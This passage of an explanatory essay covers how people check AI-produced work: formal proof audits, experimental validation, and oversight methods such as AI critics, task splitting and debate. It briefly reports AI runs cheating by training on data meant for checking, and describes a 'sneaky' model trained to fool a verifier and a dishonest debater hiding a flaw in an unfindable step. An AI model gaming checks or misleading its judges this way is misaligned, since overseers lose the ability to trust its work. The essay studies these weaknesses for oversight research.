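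Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as having infinite conjugacy classes, a property the critique said they lack, but does not report auditing OpenAI's proof or its formal statement. So Zhou's paper does not contradict Kallel and El Louadi's narrow claim. But it weakens their conclusion that the experts failed, because anyone who wants to know whether Connes's conjecture is true can now read a conventional proof instead of OpenAI's 223 lines.

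### How many claims experts can audit

Kallel and El Louadi also measured the formal files for all ten of OpenAI's August results. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. A human auditor needs to read only the statements, so Lean removes nearly all the reading. But the twelve statement files contain 218 local definitions, which the files supply themselves instead of taking from Mathlib, and the auditor has to compare each one with its standard meaning. One file has only three local definitions and another has 60.

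Their model of the resulting shortage has three quantities. Let *g* be the cost of generating one machine-checked claim, *a* the expert hours needed to audit its statement, and *H* the hours that qualified experts have available each year. Then

$$\text{claims per year} = \frac{\text{budget}}{g}, \qquad \text{audits per year} = \frac{H}{a}$$

OpenAI reported a computing cost below $2,000 per problem in August. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one branch of mathematics at $2,000 per claim, which yields 500 claims. Suppose 20 people know both that branch and Lean, and each can spare 50 hours a year, so *H* is 1,000 hours. If the theorem itself takes two hours to audit and each local definition takes one, a typical August file, with about 18 definitions, takes 20 hours. The experts can audit 50 of the 500 claims each year.

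| Assumptions | Claims per year | Audits per year | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per claim, 18 local definitions | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| $200 per claim, 18 local definitions | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| $2,000 per claim, all definitions from Mathlib | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| $200 per claim, all definitions from Mathlib | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI drives *g* toward zero while nothing does the same for *a*, and that *H* will hardly grow for some years. The example of the Riemann hypothesis suggests they are too pessimistic about *a*. Once specialists have vetted a definition, every later claim can use it with almost no extra work, which raises the number of audits in the table tenfold. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but new research often needs new concepts, and someone has to vet each one at least once.

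AI systems can now write definitions as fast as proofs, which could produce huge libraries that nobody has vetted. Axiom's proof already draws on such a library. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports well-coordinated large-scale formalization but warns that a rush to formalize everything would be a waste at best and more likely do lasting damage.

The model leaves out two things that work in opposite directions. Experts need to audit only the claims that someone wants to rely on, so it may do little harm if they audit a small share. But machine checking removes a safeguard, because a referee who works through a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it and will probably notice if the theorem is badly stated. Kallel and El Louadi point out that when a kernel checks the proof instead, nobody reads the statement unless someone makes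 that a separate job. They want journals to name and credit whoever does that job.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This time the company also published how many problems it had attempted.

OpenAI wrote that it was sharing formal versions of "many of the proofs." The share depends on what one counts. Xena reports that around 45 percent of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. By theorem, the count is 290, but for about 38 of these the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. The remaining 252 or so equal 35 percent of the number of papers, or 68 percent of the release's 372 problems if each theorem answers a different problem.

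One paper with incomplete code claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the papers nobody had yet worked through all four of his questions, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

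OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three was among the papers with Lean code. A kernel would very probably have caught the error, since an equation with a wrong sign usually can't be derived.

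The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. One mistake caused all three, and about 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not be in one without it. The subject of the withdrawn work may be more informative. One of the three papers was about Weil classes, which are in the same area as the Hodge conjecture, and Mathlib still lacks basic definitions in that area. If AI systems formalize mainly what Mathlib already covers, human referees will have to judge the papers in other areas.

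### Whether people know what they haven't read

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read it, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it. The three concluded that formal verifications of computer programs could not earn the same trust, because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read.

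The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. About three hours after the statement appeared, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The certification largely answers the objection about correctness, but not the one about responsibility. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes theorems Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He would not claim to know they are true until he had studied them and convinced himself.

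The 1979 objection is now weak as an argument about reliability. Human readers missed an error in Voevodsky's work for years, and the Kepler referees could not finish checking the proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a kernel's check, and programs by different people have produced the same result on the Riemann proof. But De Millo and his coauthors were right that acceptance is a social process. Dozens of people helped certify the Riemann proof, but they compared statements and ran checkers instead of reading the argument.

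Friedman's standard for knowledge is coherent, but it would exclude much of what mathematicians already use. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred people, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced it complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when two of them settled it in a proof of more than 1,200 pages. In the meantime, many people cited the theorem on the authority of specialists. Relying on a proof checker's kernel also means trusting an authority, but one that outsiders can test much more easily.

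Defenders of unread proofs usually reply to critics that truth and understanding are separate goods, and that a formal proof can establish truth on its own. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that a proof is valuable mainly for what it helps people understand. Fukui accepts this and says that a certified but unexplained theorem leaves an "understanding debt." Mathematicians wouldn't need to understand a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis to establish that the hypothesis is true, but they couldn't apply the proof's methods to other problems until they understood why it worked.

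Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read. Fukui notes that academia currently gives barely any credit for such work, because a guide to someone else's proof doesn't count as a theorem. AI systems could probably reuse the argument without waiting for a readable version. Mathematicians could then certify more and more theorems with less basis for deciding which ones matter.

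## Experiments and real-world outcomes as the judge

Proof checkers can settle only claims that someone can prove. Most claims in science and practical life can't be proved, but people can often settle them by experiment, measurement or later events instead of expert opinion. This is outcome validation. Its defenders argue that it works even when nobody is qualified to assess the work itself. For example, someone who can't judge a drug's design can still count how many patients recover.

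Chess is the clearest example. No human has had a realistic chance against the best chess programs for about twenty years, and grandmasters often can't explain why a program rates one move above another, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, test each proposed change to the code by having the new version play the old one, often for tens of thousands of games, and keep the change if the new version scores better.

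They need so many games because most improvements are tiny. Under the Elo system, which chess players use to rate strength, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score this share of the points:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A change that adds two rating points raises the expected score from 50 percent to 50.3 percent. Luck would hide that difference over 100 games, but computers can play 100,000. So people can keep improving a system whose play they can't judge, as long as the outcomes are clear and easy to collect.

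### Blind prediction of protein structures

Outcomes in science are rarely that easy to obtain, but researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have had a fair test since 1994. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold up, and measuring the folded shape can take a laboratory months or years. Every two years, the organizers of a contest called CASP collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so competitors can't look up the answers. Competing groups see only the order of the amino acids and submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors judge the predictions by comparing them with the measurements, so a persuasive explanation doesn't improve a group's result.

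The assessors lay each prediction over the measured structure and find the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter.) The main score is the average of these four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, had a median score of about 92 out of 100 for how closely its predictions matched structures determined by experiment. Researchers generally consider a score of 90 to be about as good as an experimental measurement. No expert could have established this accuracy by studying the predictions alone.

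But experts had still produced the answer key, and measured structures can be wrong. AlphaFold did badly on one protein in the 2020 contest. Specialists later reanalyzed the laboratory data, using AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, and concluded that the original structure was probably wrong. TheoPhysEval reports a similar experience with GPT-6 Astra, but its physicists had only their own calculations to correct, whereas the specialists in CASP could go back to laboratory data.

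### A drug, a hypothesis and an enzyme

AI-proposed drugs take longer to test. The furthest along is probably rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. AI systems at Insilico Medicine chose the protein to target and designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months and describes a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

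In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the first results in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares the gain with a threshold of about 80 milliliters, above which a change matters to patients.

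This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters at the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 on placebo. These imply a difference of about 119 milliliters between the groups, with an interval from roughly −11 to 248, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug had no effect. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* notes that the data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive." The developers write in *AI Meets IPF* that "none of these advances matter if the drugs can't prove themselves." In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require.

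A 2025 laboratory experiment compared an AI system's ideas with an expert's. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates research hypotheses, for new ways to treat scarring of the liver. The system proposed three targets, all proteins that help control which genes are active. The group induced scarring in organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells, and used them to test drugs against these targets. Drugs against two of the three reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. Peltz had also picked two targets himself, and drugs against those didn't help.

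The experiment is good evidence that two of the AI's ideas work in organoids, though that is far from showing that they work in patients. It is weak evidence that the AI chooses better than Peltz, because if two of the five targets were going to work and the AI picked three at random, it would pick both 30 percent of the time.

The third example is a discovery whose importance nobody can judge yet. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how the agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system,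 and its job is still unknown* that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

One agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noticed evenly spaced repeats. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active, or that it does anything with these RNAs.

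The experiments therefore show that the virus uses this stretch of DNA, but not what for. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledged that the function was unknown, and it was still unknown on October 8, when Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reported the finding. Biologists can look for a function by, for example, disabling the enzyme and seeing what changes in an infection. Until they find one, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) is right to call the enzyme's usefulness unclear.

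An experiment also can't show whether the finding was new. Perfil reports that other researchers had been studying the same structures since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that one of them, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, told reporters his team at the University of Copenhagen had shared its unpublished work with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Measuring the virus can't settle this dispute, because it is about what people knew and when.

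### Whether A-Lab made anything new

Novelty was also at the center of a longer dispute about A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley. Its robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that computers have predicted. They then measure the product by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a material in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. An algorithm checks whether the attempt worked by comparing this pattern with the expected one. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted.

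Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the analysis online, and Chemistry World reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton offered to help him examine it in full. They and their coauthors checked all 43 claimed compounds, including two that had needed human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the 43 was new. They think the algorithm misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

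The most common problem involved how atoms share positions in a crystal. Two metals in a crystal can either have separate positions, which makes it ordered, or occupy the same positions at random, which makes it disordered. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained no disordered compounds, so the computer could predict an ordered version of a known disordered material and label it as new. X-ray diffraction can often distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one, but it may fail when both metals scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

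In January 2026 the A-Lab team corrected its paper. Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* explains that the team had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The team also reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. It dropped one compound that had been in the training data, stood by 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called four inconclusive, which lowers the success rate from 71 percent to 63. The team concedes the main point about novelty but not the one about identification. Leeman and colleagues think most of the 36 are wrong too. A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, had already told critics that a human could analyze the samples better than the algorithm did, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

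The robots ran experiments for 17 days, and chemists then argued for more than two years about what the robots had made. Checking AI work by experiment can therefore still depend heavily on experts, because they have to interpret the results.

### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, the sociologist who passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, thinks experiments sometimes can't settle a dispute. His best-known example began in 1969, when the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminum bars in his laboratory had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber's supporters could reply that those detectors weren't good enough. A good detector responds to gravitational waves when they arrive and to nothing else. So to know whose detector was good, physicists had to know whether detectable waves were arriving, which was what they had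 built the detectors to find out. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress.

Physicists can usually check whether an instrument works by giving it a signal they already understand. Weber's critics did this, and they also found mistakes in his work. He had reported that his detector and another laboratory's responded at the same moments, but the laboratories had recorded their times in different time zones, so the matching events were hours apart. In 2010 a few members of LIGO, a later gravitational-wave project, secretly added a fake signal to its data. Their colleagues found it and wrote a paper about it before learning that it was fake. When LIGO detected a real signal in 2015, physicists had much better reason to believe it.

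The regress is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the instrument and the phenomenon are both new and nobody can produce a known example. AI could make this situation more common, for instance if a program reported patterns that no older method could detect. A-Lab was an easier case because its team could have tested the algorithm on disordered materials that chemists had already identified, which would probably have exposed the weakness.

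### The Duhem–Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher Willard Quine pointed out a more general difficulty, which is that nobody can test a hypothesis alone. A prediction *O* follows from the hypothesis *H* only with the help of other assumptions, *A₁* to *Aₙ*, about such things as the instruments and the purity of the sample:

$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

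If *O* doesn't happen, at least one item on the left is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation when Mercury strayed, but in that case Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

A test can fail even when the hypothesis is right, but repeating the test often reduces this problem quickly. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50 percent chance of being right. Tests of it fail 95 percent of the time if it is wrong, and other faults make them fail 10 percent of the time if it is right. After one failed test, the chance that the hypothesis is right drops to about 10 percent. After a second failure in a laboratory with different equipment and samples, it drops to about 1 percent. But if both laboratories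 rely on the same bad assumption, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

The same reasoning applies to successes. A-Lab's 41 successes all depended on one algorithm and one database, so they were far from 41 independent confirmations. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring a material's composition by another method and checking whether any known material would explain the pattern equally well. Choosing those checks takes someone who knows how the original check could go wrong.

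### Choosing which ideas to test

Even a perfect experiment helps only if someone runs it on the right idea, and AI systems can propose far more ideas than laboratories can test. GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable enough to be worth trying to make. When DeepMind published the list, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 380,000, or about one in 500.

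Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 1 percent are sound, and a laboratory can run only 20 tests. If it picks ideas at random, it will test 0.2 sound ones on average. If a judge picks ideas that are ten times as likely to be sound, it will test 2 on average. The laboratory would need 200 tests to match that at random, so the judge saves it 180 tests, even if the judge cannot tell for certain whether any single idea is sound.

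A judge also makes positive results more believable. The last column of the table assumes that a test gives a positive result for 80 percent of sound ideas and 5 percent of unsound ones.

| How the laboratory picks 20 ideas | Sound ideas tested, on average | Chance of testing at least one | Share of positive results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 | 18% | 14% |
| A judge makes sound ideas ten times as likely | 2 | 88% | 64% |
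| A judge makes sound ideas half as likely | 0.1 | 10% | 7% |

If a laboratory picked ideas at random, most of its positive results would be false. The last row describes a judge who is worse than chance, which could happen if the sound ideas were unusual and the judge marked them down for it, as Boudreau and colleagues suspect grant evaluators do. Such a judge would never discover the mistake, because nobody would test the rejected ideas. A laboratory could guard against this by testing a few of them.

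Judges matter less when tests are easy to run. Stockfish's developers can test nearly every reasonable suggestion, so they hardly need to guess which ones will work. Judges also matter less when many ideas are sound. If half of the 1,000 ideas were sound, picking 20 at random would yield about 10 sound ones. The case for outcome validation is therefore weaker in fields such as drug development, where each test is expensive and most proposals are wrong.

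### An AI that chose experiments better than experts

AI may also be able to do this choosing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. The same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments for both humans and models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip and 120 hours in total.

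Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given result:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the best expert needed}}{\text{hours the model needed}}$$

If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best attempt counted. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123 on average, including their pay.

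This result was possible only because the scores came from hidden test data instead of expert opinion. Anthropic has a similarly named test, TASTE, in which models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model scores well by choosing the proposals that experienced researchers preferred, and other researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points on TASTE for disagreeing with them, but gain points on TasteVal.

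The comparison favors AI in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a computer could score in about ten minutes with little noise, and real research often lacks such a clear signal. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that AI would have the same advantage in biology, where a result may take months and be hard to interpret.

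The best experts also seem to have been more careful not to mistake luck for improvement. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest results first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

The models also didn't succeed through original ideas. An AI reviewer classified 540 of their final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so humans had no advantage in this respect. But some of the sound ideas in the worked example may have no precedent, and TasteVal doesn't show whether AI can recognize those. It also doesn't measure how well anyone chooses problems, since Jaffe and Sherburn supplied them.

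### Cost, delay and harm

Medical outcomes take years to measure, whereas TasteVal's problems took days. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a trial of another drug for the disease that rentosertib is meant to treat. The trial enrolled 1,177 patients and measured their lung capacity after 52 weeks. AI can shorten the work before such a trial, but not the time it takes to see how patients' lungs decline. If AI systems proposed 100 plausible drugs a year for this disease, testing each one in a trial of that size would require nearly 118,000 patients.

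Small trials are cheaper, but they can miss serious harm. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Around 53 people took rentosertib in Xu and colleagues' trial, so a side effect that none of them had could still occur in nearly 6 percent of patients. In the larger trial, about 785 people, roughly two thirds of the patients, took the drug, which lowers the limit to about 0.4 percent. At that rate, a side effect could still injure thousands of people if a million took the drug.

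Some outcomes become known only after the harm is done. Thalidomide's effect on unborn children eventually became unmistakable only through the children it injured. Such an outcome can show that a judgment was wrong, but it comes too late to help the people who had to make it. Other claims have no timely outcome.

### Measures that stand in for the outcome

The outcomes people care about take a long time to appear, so researchers often measure something faster that they expect to correlate with them. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) that rentosertib had improved readings on six "aging clocks," which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. A better reading might mean that a patient will live longer, or only that the drug changes those proteins.

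Doctors have mistaken an improvement in a measure for an improvement in the outcome. In the 1980s, many of them prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But when a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

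The danger grows when an AI system is trained to improve the measure, because it may find ways to raise the score without improving the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn had every run checked for cheating. The most common violation was training on data meant only for checking progress. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, which they attribute partly to careful design. Participants also never saw their scores on the final test data, so they couldn't tune their work to it directly.

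Drug developers always know what a trial will measure, so doctors can't keep the measure secret. Doctors can instead follow patients for longer and also count hospital stays and deaths, but these are rarer, so measuring them takes more patients. Among the 196 American patients in the nerandomilast trial, the higher dose clearly slowed the loss of lung capacity. It also appeared to cut the rate of flare-ups, hospital stays and deaths by 40 percent, but the confidence interval ran from a 70 percent reduction to a 22 percent increase.

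## Human judges helped by AI

A judge who can't find the error in a long piece of AI work may still recognize it when someone points it out. AI systems can search for errors quickly and cheaply, so researchers have tried to make checking easier by giving judges AI assistants.

To measure whether an assistant helps, researchers need questions that somebody can already answer. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave non-specialists exam questions on unfamiliar subjects, along with a chat assistant that often made mistakes. People with the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people alone. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the judges' ability and that of experts who know the answers. Leike pointed out in his 2024 talk that the design becomes impossible once no expert is better than the AI.

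OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments relied on the strong model to generalize well from a weak judge's flawed labels, without improving the judge. The strong model did poorly at predicting which responses people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that training on unaided human ratings won't scale, though he noted that people differ from small models.

### Critiques that point to errors

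The simplest kind of help is a critique. One AI system produces an answer, a second describes any flaws it finds, and the judge checks whether they are real before deciding. OpenAI tried this with computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. OpenAI then trained critic models to point out such bugs, and these models missed significantly fewer than ChatGPT did.

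In a follow-up test, participants had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Those helped by an AI critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Leike warned that planted flaws are hard to make realistic, so a critic that finds them may still miss the mistakes AI systems make by themselves.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of AI models, using the weaker model in each pair as the judge. The stronger model solved a programming problem or visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and then a critic agreed or disagreed. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

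The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but it makes sense, because a judge who takes the critic's word is only trusting a different AI system. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

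Developers can also train an AI system to write work that is easier to check. In another OpenAI experiment, an "honest" model tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions to grade-school math problems, while a "sneaky" model tried to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the honest model's work, whereas they got worse under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers. But the model trained for clarity solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting it think privately before writing the clear version.

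### Splitting a task into parts

Another way to help is to break a question that is too hard to judge into smaller ones that are easy enough to judge. People or AI systems answer the smaller questions, and somebody combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues built a training method called iterated amplification around this idea in 2018.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested human-AI collaboration on 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model split each question into parts, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People then answered the parts on which its confidence was below 80 percent, and the model combined everything into a final answer. These answers were more accurate than those of people working unaided, by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and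 10 on questions that required searching for facts. Each group contained a few dozen questions at most, so these figures are rough.

On three sets of questions about deception, splitting didn't help at all. Xu and colleagues think the model had divided those questions by the topic of the conversation, when the task was to judge whether a participant was lying. People can therefore answer every part correctly and still get the original question wrong, unless someone notices that the parts don't cover it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining the answers is also a problem, because neither splitting nor debate has a good way to handle evidence whose errors are correlated.

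### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each system tries to find the weakest point in the other's case, and the argument narrows until the judge can decide the point that remains.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. The first debater submits a large change to a program. The second claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step and replies that the value is right. The second disputes one step, a call to a library of shared code, arguing that the library doesn't behave as the first debater says. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the documentation describes a different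 version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

Theoretical computer science gives some reason to expect this to work. A judge with limited computing time can check answers to problems in NP if one untrusted party supplies a written proof. Irving and his coauthors showed that the same judge can decide any question in the class PSPACE when two debaters compete. PSPACE consists of the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. It contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

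Board games show why a second debater adds so much. Suppose a judge must decide whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. There may be far too many possible games to examine. But if two debaters who play perfectly play a single game, each defending one answer, the judge only has to see who won. If a forced win exists, the debater who claims it will win whatever the opponent does.

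The judge may not even have to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made up of *m* simple steps, each combining two earlier values. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, then its claimed result and its two inputs, which takes at most

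$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. For about a million steps that is 23 bits, and for a billion it is 33.

The general theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so they will find a winning argument if one exists, and that the judge is never wrong about the small question at the end. It also assumes that the original question breaks down into steps with definite answers. Many important questions don't obviously break down this way.

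### A flaw that neither side can find

The assumption that debaters are all-powerful mattered a great deal. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can make a long argument in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it. She called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had arisen spontaneously in practice debates.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that 8051 is prime. She splits her claim into three parts: it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. (If it had any factors besides 1 and itself, at least one would be below 90.) Bob has to challenge the false part. With a number this small, he can find the factor 83 and challenge the third part.

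Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that at least one range contains a factor, but he can only guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten more. If only one range in the first ten contains a factor, and the same is true each time Alice splits the correct range, Bob has one chance in a thousand of having picked a range with a factor after three rounds. The judge will almost certainly end up looking at a true statement and decide for Alice.

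In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. Many arguments probably have no quick test. A safety argument with a thousand plausible steps might contain one false step that no AI system can find, and the judge couldn't tell it from an argument with no false steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is proportional to the size of that error.

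With ten ranges and one hidden factor, Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false. That gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true, even though he is certain that Alice's overall claim is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She therefore can't gain much from arguments that confuse both of them.

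The method protects the judge at the cost of rejecting some correct arguments. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only under two conditions. First, she must be able to answer every part of her own argument correctly. Second, the argument must be stable, so that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, stability requires

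$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some reasonably small number ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4. But if an argument has 100 parts and needs every one of them, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent doubt about each part could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The method therefore suits conclusions with evidence to spare. It saves little or nothing on a long proof in which every step is essential.

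The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error about a year later, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

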